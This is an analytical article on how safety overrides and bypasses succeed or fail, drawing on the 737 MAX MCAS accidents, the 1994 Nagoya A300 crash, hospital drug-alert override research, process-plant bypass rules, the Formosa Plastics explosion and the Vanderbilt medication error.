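When an aircraft's nose drops unexpectedly, the pilot will naturally pull back on the column. On the older 737 NG, column cutout switches interrupted nose-down trim, including automatic trim, when the pilot pulled far enough back, and nose-up trim when the pilot pushed far enough forward. The pilot did not need to find a special control or know which part of the aircraft had failed. Another switch could override the column cutout if it operated falsely.

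MCAS was meant to make the column heavier for a pilot who was already pulling back, for example in a tight turn, and the column cutout would have disabled it at that moment. Boeing therefore designed MCAS to bypass the cutout for nose-down trim. While MCAS was active, pulling back still moved the elevators but no longer stopped the stabiliser.

The same signal that bypassed the cutout also made the motor run faster. Lemme puts the MCAS rate at three times the usual flaps-up rate. At the slower rate, 2.5 degrees of movement would have taken nearly half a minute instead of about nine seconds. Lemme also believes that losing the column cutout made some pilots slower to respond to an MCAS malfunction. This is an engineer's judgement, not a measured result, but a pilot might understandably expect a strong pull on the column to work.

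Boeing had concluded that pilots could return the aircraft to steady, level flight with either the column alone or the trim. Its simulator tests used a stabiliser movement with the rate and duration of an MCAS command, and it assumed that pilots would react promptly. In the accidents, MCAS moved the stabiliser again every few seconds. The column was adequate as an initial response, but the FAA found that several movements together could put the stabiliser so far out of position that the crew could not counter it with the elevators alone.

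### Two cutout switches with one function

Pilots could also stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser motor. Every 737 has two cutout switches between the pilots' seats for this purpose. On the NG, the switches had different functions, according to flight manual documents obtained by *The Seattle Times* (Baker and Gates, 2019, *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*). The left switch could disable the pilots' thumb switches, while the right one, labelled "AUTO PILOT", could disable automatic trim and leave the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either switch turned off all electric trim, so pilots could not shut off MCAS without also losing their thumb switches.

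The older layout dates from when the 737 had two trim motors, one for the pilots and one for the autopilot, each with its own cutout switch. According to Satcom Guru, Boeing replaced the two motors with one on the NG but kept the two separate electrical connections. Lemme warns that this analysis rests partly on diagrams from the internet and may contain mistakes.

Lemme saw no benefit in the change Boeing made on the MAX. If Boeing had kept the NG's wiring, it could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to flip the "AUTO PILOT" switch and keep trimming with their thumb switches. Lemme told Baker and Gates there was "no doubt in my mind" that the crew of the Ethiopian Airlines MAX that crashed less than five months later would then have been fine.

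Boeing replied that its procedure for a runaway stabiliser had always told pilots to flip both switches, so the new wiring matched the procedure. It said it had kept two switches so that the cockpit would be the same for crews. Neither Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines captain and a spokesman for its pilots' union, nor a veteran 737 test pilot could think of a procedure that called for only one switch. The procedure seems to have been written for a different fault, in which the motor itself keeps running in one direction and the crew has to cut all power to it.

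Doug Moss, an aviation consultant who had flown Boeing aircraft as a commercial pilot, defended the single action on other grounds. He said a pilot pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no condition to troubleshoot and needs "gut-level instinctive things to do". On the NG, a pilot who flipped only the left switch by mistake would lose the thumb switches and leave the automatic trim running.

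This is a good argument for making the first action simple, but not for leaving the thumb switches off for the rest of the flight. With the NG's wiring, a crew could flip both switches at once, as trained, and later turn the left one back on to recover electric trim. If the stabiliser started moving by itself again, they could turn the switch off again.

At least one MAX crew had time to experiment with the cutout switches. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with different pilots, the captain moved the switches to cutout, then back to normal. The problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand with the wheel until they landed. On an NG, the captain could have tried restoring power to the thumb switches alone.

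The older wiring would have given the Ethiopian crew a better option than the one they had, but Lemme is too confident about them. Boeing would have had to write and distribute a new procedure, and the crew would have had to choose the right switch while several warnings were going off.

The FAA did little to draw pilots' attention to the change. Baker and Gates found that its list of differences between the two models mentioned new labels on the cutout panel but not that the switches now worked differently.

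### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, gives the take-off time as 05:38 UTC, and Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the time of the accident as 05:44. The crew had about six minutes in the air.

Shortly after lift-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the reading from the right sensor. The captain's stick-shaker began warning of a stall. The captain was flying by hand, and once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain partly reversed this movement with the thumb switches. Five seconds after that correction ended, MCAS acted again.

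This time the captain fully countered the new movement, but some of the first one remained, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then, according to the flight data, used them. Boeing had told pilots to follow this procedure after the Lion Air crash, and it did stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

The cutout had also disabled the thumb switches for electric trim while the stabiliser was still in the wrong place, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They could now correct the trim only with the trim wheel, and they do not appear to have been able to turn it, probably because the forces on the tail, which grow with speed, were too great. The end of Boeing's checklist did suggest that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the load before flipping the cutout switches. Taking the same two actions in that order would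 have left the crew with much less force to hold on the column.

The crew apparently turned the power back on, which restored both the thumb switches and MCAS. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief nose-up commands from the thumb switches, and the stabiliser responded. Five seconds after the second command, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing everyone on board.

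The crew's decision to restore power is easier to understand given that the cutout had disabled electric trim, which they needed to recover from the first malfunction. On the MAX, they could not restore electric trim without also restoring MCAS. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew had corrected several nose-down movements with electric trim before using the cutout, and the trim wheel was then enough to get them to their destination. The cutout was the same on both flights, but it was safe only if the stabiliser was already close to where it should be, or if the pilots had the strength and time to move it there by hand.

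### What the redesign changed

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had made several changes to MCAS:

- MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors. If they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it shuts down for the rest of the flight, along with Speed Trim, an older function that moves the stabiliser as speed changes.
- It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. Releasing a thumb switch no longer resets it.
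- It has a limit on the total distance it can move the stabiliser. The limit leaves the elevators enough authority for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the column alone.
- Each flight computer now checks the other's trim commands, and can block a false one without waiting for the pilots.

On both accident flights, the sensors disagreed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the first change alone would have kept MCAS from acting. The other changes cover faults that the comparison does not catch. For example, if one sensor's wiring fails in a way the aircraft can detect, MCAS keeps using the other sensor alone. If that sensor then gave a false high reading, MCAS could still act, but only once and by no more than 2.5 degrees.

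Pilots lose little when MCAS shuts down automatically. The FAA says the warning light for this condition requires no action from them, and flight tests confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without MCAS. If a system can detect its own fault and its loss is easy to tolerate, it is a good candidate for switching itself off, so that the operator doesn't have to recognise when to override it.

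Boeing also revised the runaway-stabiliser checklist. The steps pilots must memorise now include controlling speed with the thrust levers and using electric trim to reduce the force on the column. Boeing added a note that flying slower makes the trim wheel easier to turn. It tested how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the wheel, and the FAA accepted that the system met its requirements up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

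MCAS still bypasses the column cutout because it has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so pulling does not stop it from moving the stabiliser nose-down. The FAA's summary of the design changes does not include a return to separate cutout switches either. Boeing instead limited what MCAS can do, which made the existing overrides more adequate. A pilot should now be able to keep the aircraft level just by pulling on the column, as Boeing had believed was possible with the original design.

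### Nagoya, 1994: an override that was too narrow

The crew of China Airlines flight 140 had the opposite problem. When they pushed against the autopilot, they overrode its control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser. Their Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission used the aircraft's recorders to reconstruct the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

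The first officer was flying the approach by hand and, at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggered the go lever, a control on the throttles that commands a go-around. The engines sped up, the aircraft levelled off above its proper path, and the captain told the first officer to disengage go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, with the aircraft still in that mode, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot did so, or why, but thought they may have wanted help getting back to the correct path.

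The autopilots were now commanding a climb while the first officer was pushing the column forward to descend. On this aircraft, a firm enough push disconnected the autopilot from the elevators for as long as the pilot kept pushing, but left it connected to the stabiliser. The harder the first officer pushed, the further the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. In 18 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit. The A300's stabiliser has about three times the area of its elevators, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account of the accident, so the first officer would eventually be unable to hold the nose down with the elevators.

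Nothing in the cockpit made the conflict obvious. The first officer pressed the electric trim switch three times to lighten the column, but the switch did nothing while the autopilot was engaged. The trim wheels turned as the stabiliser moved, but they were out of the pilots' line of sight in a dark cockpit. Airbus had planned a sound to warn of stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked it to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, so Airbus removed the sound whenever the autopilot was in command.

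After about 30 seconds the first officer disconnected the autopilots. This stopped them from moving the stabiliser but left it at 12.3 degrees. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," the first officer told the captain. The electric trim switches would have worked again by then, unlike those on the Ethiopian aircraft after the cutout. But the pilots did not realise that the stabiliser was out of position, and it stayed there for more than 20 seconds.

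As the aircraft slowed and its angle of attack increased, another protective system, the automatic stall protection, raised the engines to full thrust. On an aircraft with engines below the wings, more thrust pushes the nose up. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and briefly reduced power, but could not stop the nose from rising. The captain then decided to go around and added thrust again. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, its nose eventually reaching 53 degrees above the horizon, before it stalled and fell. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the go lever.

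The captain may have believed, perhaps from experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could override the autopilot indefinitely. Airbus' manual described pushing against the autopilot as a protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, but also warned that doing so could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The commission thought pilots could read this as both a recommendation and a prohibition, and criticised the manual for giving no criterion for when to override.

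Pilots had overrides with a suitable scope. Pressing the disconnect button as soon as the autopilot opposed them would have stopped the stabiliser before it moved far. Turning the trim wheel by hand would have disconnected the automatic trim and moved the stabiliser back. At Helsinki in 1989, the captain of another A300 accidentally triggered the go levers and pushed against the autopilot in much the same way. The aircraft pitched up more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots, but the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel.

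There had been two other close calls, one on an A300 in 1985 and one on an Airbus A310 at Moscow in 1991, which pitched up to about 88 degrees and stalled repeatedly before its crew regained control. After the 1985 incident, Airbus changed the autopilot so that a force of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the column would disconnect it completely, except in go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing. The reason for the exception may be that an accidental disconnection is especially dangerous near the ground, but it meant that the same push disconnected the autopilot completely in some modes and not in others.

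In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed this as "recommended", not "mandatory", and China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight computer next needed repair, but none did in the ten months before the accident. The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots when the first officer pushed on the column, and would have kept the stabiliser from moving so far out of position.

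French regulators made the modification compulsory in August 1994, and China Airlines finished installing it by 7 September. In most situations, pushing hard against the autopilot now disconnected it from both the elevators and the stabiliser. But the commission warned that, because of the 400-foot limit, the autopilot could still stay engaged and trim against the pilot, as it had at Nagoya, if the pilot began a go-around close to the ground and pushed to keep the nose from rising too far.

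## Preventing needless overrides and bypasses left in place

The exception that kept the A300's autopilot engaged at Nagoya was probably meant to prevent accidental disconnections, but it also made it harder for the crew to override the autopilot when they needed to. Making any override harder to use carries the same risk.

Operators may override a system needlessly because they hit the control by accident, misjudge the situation, or act out of habit without thinking about the situation. Forgetting to remove a bypass is a separate problem. Designers can use several kinds of obstacles, but each works against only some of these errors.

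| Obstacle | Error it mainly reduces | How it can hinder a warranted override |
|---|---|---|
| A guard over the switch, such as a hinged cover | Bumping the control or grabbing the wrong one | Takes an extra moment, and is easy to fumble in smoke or darkness |
| A second confirming step | Slips that the operator notices at once | Adds time, and a hurried operator may think the first step was enough |
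| A typed reason | Overrides the operator can't justify | Takes attention at the busiest moment |
| A second person's approval | Misjudgements that someone else would catch | The other person may be busy, absent or less well informed |
| A time limit | Bypasses that people forget | Protection may return while the work still requires it to be off |
| A standing alarm or light | Forgotten bypasses, and colleagues not knowing about them | Adds to the noise and can mask another alarm |
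| A log | Repeated misuse that managers can spot later | Causes no delay, but fear of blame may make an operator hesitate |

A guard does little to stop an operator who has decided to override for a bad reason. The Trident crew at Staines meant to disable the stick-pusher, and a cover over the lever would have delayed them by perhaps a second. They would probably have accepted a confirmation prompt too. An obstacle would have helped only if it had shown them that the droops were retracted.

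Typed reasons often become a formality. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* covers 73 pharmacists who overrode 93,010 safety alerts in the last three months of 2024. They could choose among four buttons to give a reason, and they chose "Clinician Reviewed" 89.4% of the time. The drug-interaction alerts they overrode all concerned severe interactions, but they typed an explanation for only 1.2% of them. A form that asked for a specific fact, such as the patient's latest blood test result, would make the pharmacist look it up but would take longer.

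A second person's approval helps only if that person checks what they are approving. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes a column on medical errors, describes a nurse who injected Levophed, a drug that raises blood pressure, straight into a patient's vein instead of diluting it and giving it as a drip. Another nurse had co-signed without looking at the drug or knowing how the first nurse planned to give it.

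Stronger obstacles change what people do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital computer system that flagged prescriptions at three levels of severity. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The hospital used the levels for different kinds of prescribing problem, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the obstacle. They also do not show how many of the flagged prescriptions should have gone through.

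### A trial of a nearly unskippable alert

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured both the benefit and the harm of a strong obstacle. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quoted Strom as calling this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

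The researchers randomly divided 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals into two groups. If someone in the first group tried to prescribe the two drugs together, the computer blocked the order. The prescriber could override the block only by certifying that the patient needed both drugs, using a method the researchers had deliberately made inconvenient. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the prescriber had to call the pharmacy. The second group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a warning from a pharmacist.

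The researchers counted an alert as successful if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The near-hard stop succeeded for 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), and the usual safeguard for 20 of 148 (13.5%).

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the first group had not promptly received a drug they needed. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days. None came to harm. The same board had originally rejected the study because the stop seemed so sure to work that the board thought it unethical to leave the other patients with the usual safeguard.

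At the second group's success rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded anyway, so the stop changed the outcome of roughly 85 orders. The four delays amount to about one for every 21 changed orders. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many serious bleeds the changes prevented, which the count of changed orders doesn't measure. A prescriber who gave up within ten minutes may have been right to do so, or may have had a patient who needed both drugs. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals still received the combination after the trial, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

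The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. A call lets the prescriber explain their reasons, which a blocked order does not, although most prescribers in the trial's second group went ahead anyway. A hospital that wanted to keep the stronger stop could have a pharmacist review every abandoned order the same day. This should prevent a three-day delay, though it would not prevent every delay.

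### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Most drug alerts are much easier to dismiss than the one in Strom's trial, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined results from earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

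It is much harder to say how many of these overrides were mistakes. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, an earlier review of 23 studies, found that expert reviewers judged 63.4% to 100% of drug-allergy alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study, but 0% to 95% of drug-interaction alert overrides. Differences in the studies' alert systems and criteria probably explain more of this spread than careless judging, which is an unlikely explanation because the reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another.

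At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" drug interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. The system produced false alerts partly because it compared prescriptions over too long a period and ignored some test results.

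In contrast, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices whose managers had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts, but reviewers judged only 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The researchers drew their sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the typical prescriber may have done better.

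A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are ignoring good advice. Researchers still rely on it heavily, perhaps because a computer can count overrides, while someone has to read patients' records to judge them. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, only three of which reported whether overrides were appropriate. Five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues included looked at what happened to patients.

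### How false alerts become a habit

If 97 of every 100 alerts need no action, a doctor who clicks past all of them will be right 97 times. The doctor saves time on each one and rarely sees any harm from it. After enough repetitions, the doctor may click before thinking about the patient, even on the three alerts that need action.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tried to measure this process at a hospital in Singapore. They studied an alert about urinary catheters, which can cause infections if they stay in too long. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. The average patient triggered more than 30 alerts. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts, and dismissed 72.5% within three seconds. They took 5.9 seconds on average to deal with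 their first alert, but 2.4 seconds by their 60th.

The researchers gave each doctor a habit score, H, which changed after every alert:

H(new) = H(old) + α × (a − H(old))

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. Every doctor's habit score started at zero because the alert was new. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to about 0.65, and a single proper response lowers it only to about 0.59. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. Junior and senior doctors dismissed alerts at similar speeds.

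Habit is a plausible explanation, but the score is a running average of past dismissals, so the result mainly shows that dismissals come in runs. Dismissing the alert only postponed it, so a doctor whose patient obviously needed a catheter might dismiss it every time for the same sensible reason. The speeds are somewhat better evidence of habit, since doctors dismissed 13% of the alerts in under a second, too fast to read them. But a doctor who has seen the same message 30 times doesn't need to read it again.

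Repetition seems to matter more than how long an alert has been in use. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and also less likely when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, which suggests that clinicians do not simply tire of a message. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that overrides did increase at one hospital over 18 months, most of all among doctors who received the most alerts.

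The first step is therefore to remove false and repeated alerts, before making the remaining ones harder to dismiss. An extra click on every alert may become part of the habit of dismissing alerts, a problem that also affects the approval prompts some AI agents show. Hospitals have tried sorting alerts by severity and requiring a justification for overriding the most serious, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that the evidence so far comes from single-site studies showing that these measures are feasible.

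### Managing bypasses in process plants

A doctor's override of an alert is over in seconds, but a bypass in a chemical plant may last for days. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic safety functions that, for example, close a valve when the pressure gets too high. Technicians bypass these functions during repairs. Operators bypass them during start-up, when low flow is normal, though it would signal danger in a running plant.

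Even a short bypass can matter. Suppose a safety function fails on one in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it. If technicians also leave it in bypass for 1% of the year, or less than four days, it will be unavailable on about two in 100 occasions. This doubles the risk unless something else protects the plant during the bypass.

IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety functions, sets out how plants should control bypasses:

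- **Authorisation:** The plant protects the bypass control against unauthorised use, for instance with a key or a password, and someone with the authority to do so approves each use.
- **Substitute protection:** The process may continue only if other measures provide enough protection. An operator might watch a second pressure gauge, ready to shut the process down by hand.
- **Time limit:** The plant decides in advance how long it can safely run with the function in bypass.
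- **Display:** Operators can see that the function is off, and the plant records the bypass in a log so that the next shift knows about it too.
- **Restoration:** Written procedures cover how to remove the bypass and return the function to service.

A time limit can either end a bypass automatically or sound an alarm when the time is up. Ending it automatically means nobody can forget it, but the safety function may come back while a technician is still working on the sensor and shut down the plant unnecessarily. An alarm lets a person check that the work is finished, but that person can also silence it and carry on. An automatic end is better when an unnecessary shutdown would only cost money, but an alarm may be safer when a sudden shutdown is itself dangerous.

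### Formosa Plastics, 2004

On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, was cleaning an empty reactor. The factory made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), reconstructs what most likely happened next.

The operator went to the lower floor to drain the cleaning water but walked to the wrong reactor, which was in the same position in a different group of four. That reactor was in use, at a pressure of about 70 pounds per square inch. An interlock kept its bottom valve closed whenever the pressure exceeded 10 pounds per square inch, so the valve did not open when the operator turned the switch. The operator probably thought the valve was broken.

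The factory's interlock kept a reactor's bottom valve closed under high pressure. But if a reactor overheated and the usual remedies failed, operators were supposed to open the valve to connect it to an empty reactor. The previous owner, Borden Chemical, had therefore provided an emergency air hose that bypassed the interlock and opened the valve directly. The operator used the hose to open the valve, releasing about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride into the building. Nobody had told the workers upstairs about the bypass, and they were still trying to relieve the reactor's pressure when the vapour exploded, killing five people and seriously injuring three.

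Operators needed a supervisor's permission to use the hose, but nothing physically stopped them from using it without permission. The lower floor had no display showing whether a reactor was running, and operators there did not normally carry radios, so the operator would have had to climb the stairs to find out why the valve was stuck. When Formosa bought the factory in 2002, it also cut the group leaders in each area, who were experienced workers and had known when a bypass was acceptable. After they left, one shift supervisor covered the whole plant.

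Both owners had warnings. In 1992 a Borden safety study recommended that a supervisor witness every interlock bypass and that the emergency hose system require a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. About two months before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission and emptied a working reactor into a tank, which vented vinyl chloride outdoors. Formosa then retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion happened three weeks after the deadline.

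Formosa's factory in Delaware City, Delaware, had stronger protection, with two locks on each reactor's bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, although the rules required leaving it. From there, the control room operator could not see which reactor was being drained. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and emptied it, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

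After the Illinois explosion, Formosa's other PVC factories began requiring a manager's signature for each bypass, a statement of what would protect the plant during it, and a review every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a policy like this, combined with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

A signed permit suits planned maintenance but could take too long if a reactor were overheating late at night. The supervisor's key that Borden's study proposed would be quicker, provided the supervisor was nearby. A pressure gauge beside each valve would have been better still, because it would not have delayed a warranted override. An operator would expect high pressure in a real emergency, but one who thought the reactor held only cleaning water would have seen from the gauge that something was wrong.

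The factory also had bypasses that people could easily leave in place by mistake. Workers used wooden blocks to keep the fire-suppression sprays from starting during maintenance, and nobody controlled their use. A toggle switch disabled the gas detectors, and its position was the only sign that they were off.

### Drug cabinets and the Vanderbilt error

Many hospitals store drugs on the ward in computerised cabinets. Normally a nurse selects the patient and can take out only the drugs that a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has checked. In an emergency, the patient may not be able to wait for the pharmacist's check, so the cabinet has an override that lets the nurse take out drugs from a wider list.

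On 26 December 2017, a patient waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville felt anxious about being in the machine. A doctor ordered the sedative Versed. The pharmacy approved the order at 2:49 p.m., which made the drug available without an override. A few minutes later, a nurse searched the drug cabinet for Versed under the patient's name but did not find it. The cabinet searched by generic name by default, and Versed is a brand name for midazolam.

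The nurse chose the override function, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The screen showed a red warning that overrides were for urgent orders. The nurse, who was talking to a trainee, went past it. Unlike Versed, vecuronium comes as a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, and the nurse read the mixing instructions on the vial without checking the name again. The nurse gave the injection and left. The patient was in cardiac arrest when staff called for help at 3:29, and died the next day.

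The override made the error possible, but the nurse used it to find a drug that the pharmacist had already approved. A cabinet searchable by brand name could have shown midazolam for "Versed" and removed the reason to override.

The nurse later told Tennessee's nursing board that overriding the cabinets was an everyday part of the job at Vanderbilt. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on drug cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides elsewhere too. Its explanations include poor training, confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed, and nurses trying to avoid queues. If nurses regularly have to override to get ordinary drugs, they will soon start clicking past warnings that overrides are for emergencies.

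Prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide. Patient Safety Solutions reports that a spokesman for the district attorney said overriding the cabinet's safeguards was central to the charge. In *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) warned that the same kind of error could happen at any hospital because the weaknesses in these systems were so common. ISMP opposed the prosecution and called for hospitals to fix those weaknesses.

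Hospitals have several ways to make such an error less likely:

- They can limit overrides to urgent cases or to times when a prescriber is directly supervising, as Vanderbilt University Medical Center advised its staff in 2021.
- They can make nurses select a clinical reason before the cabinet opens. This also helps managers find out why nurses are overriding and fix the cause.
- They can require at least five letters of a drug's name in an override search, as medication-safety specialists have recommended since the accident. Typing "Verse" would not have brought up vecuronium.
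- They can have nurses scan the drug's barcode at the bedside, which checks it against the patient's orders after it has left the cabinet. Vanderbilt planned to introduce scanning in the radiology department, where the patient received the injection.

Vanderbilt also removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could obtain by override, but it kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, available that way because emergency teams might need it immediately. When federal inspectors visited in November 2018, a pharmacist showed them that staff could still override the cabinet to get rocuronium. Its storage bin carried an orange warning that the drug stops breathing.

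## Recognising in time that an override is needed

An override can be easy to reach and switch off exactly the right thing, and still fail because the operator uses it too late. Engineers can treat this as a time budget, into which every step up to working the control has to fit:

noticing + diagnosing + acting < time until nobody could recover

The crew at Sydney stayed within the budget, despite leaving a faulty autopilot engaged for 67 seconds, because they still had height.

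*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, describes simulator studies from the early 1980s that measured how quickly pilots responded to alerts calling for immediate action. Pilots took two or three seconds to detect the alert, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to begin doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds in total.

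Some operators may be too slow to override a fault even when the average response is within the time available. Suppose ten pilots face the same fault and take 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 12 seconds to override it. Their average is 5.4 seconds, but if the aircraft becomes unrecoverable after ten seconds, one of the ten crashes. In the expected-value test for allowing an override, the chance that the operator corrects a machine error can be no higher than the share of operators who finish in time. A designer therefore needs to know how long the slowest pilots take, and a test with a handful of people provides very little information about that.

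### What uses up the time

The size and speed of a fault largely determine how long people take to notice it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several experiments on this, including one from 1968 in which Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot fail during simulated approaches. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures when the autopilot drifted off course at a quarter of a degree per second, and 39 of 216 when it stopped controlling the aircraft. Without a caution light, they took about 7 seconds on average to detect the drift and about 16 to detect that the autopilot had stopped. A caution light reduced the number of misses.

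Beringer and Harris found an even wider spread in 1997, when they tested 24 pilots with 290 to 10,000 flight hours. The pilots responded to a sudden roll within 5 seconds. Some took over a minute to notice a slow change in pitch, and it took them up to 263 seconds to notice a slow drift in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level. A slow fault usually leaves more time, so slow detection is not always dangerous. The worst faults are fast and hard to notice. At Nagoya, the stabiliser went almost to its limit in 18 seconds without the pilots noticing.

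Once operators have noticed a problem, they may have trouble identifying it because one fault has set off several alarms. In a modern aircraft many systems share sensors, so when a sensor fails, each system that depends on it may raise its own alert. The NTSB compares the MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage quickly or find the right procedure. An FAA team had warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to find the primary failure.

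False alarms cause a similar delay. Kerstholt and Passenier gave 39 maritime students a series of disturbances to diagnose on a simulated ship. Some were false alarms, which made the students check the automatic systems more often but solve the problems more slowly, partly because they worked through them one at a time.

A fault can also take a long time to diagnose when the machine does something the operator did not know it could do. Cardosi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Dehais and colleagues, in which air traffic control told pilots in a simulator to speed up and descend. The automation instead levelled the aircraft off to stop it from going too fast. Nine of the 16 pilots did not understand what had happened. The seven who did took 18 seconds on average to reduce speed. When the researchers added cues showing the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation,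 all of the pilots responded correctly and faster. The participants came from a French aerospace engineering school and some had as little as 15 hours' experience with automated functions, so airline pilots might do better, although few of them would have encountered every unusual behaviour of their automation.

People respond much faster to something they are expecting. In early simulator studies of TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, pilots took between one and seven seconds to move the controls. In tests of a later version, an advisory alerted pilots to the other aircraft 40 seconds before the instruction, and they typically responded to the instruction in less than two seconds. They also received several instructions during the session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. When TCAS reversed an instruction, for example from descend to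 climb, pilots took longer than normal to respond.

Acting is usually the quickest step, but a hurried operator may choose the wrong control. Some pilots in the 1968 autopilot experiment noticed a failure but then disengaged the autopilot's control of the wrong axis.

### The assumptions behind the 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would respond if it moved the stabiliser when it should not. Boeing told the NTSB that it had used these four assumptions, among others, based on FAA guidance:

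1. Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
2. Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. The crew follows the memorised procedures that it learned in training.

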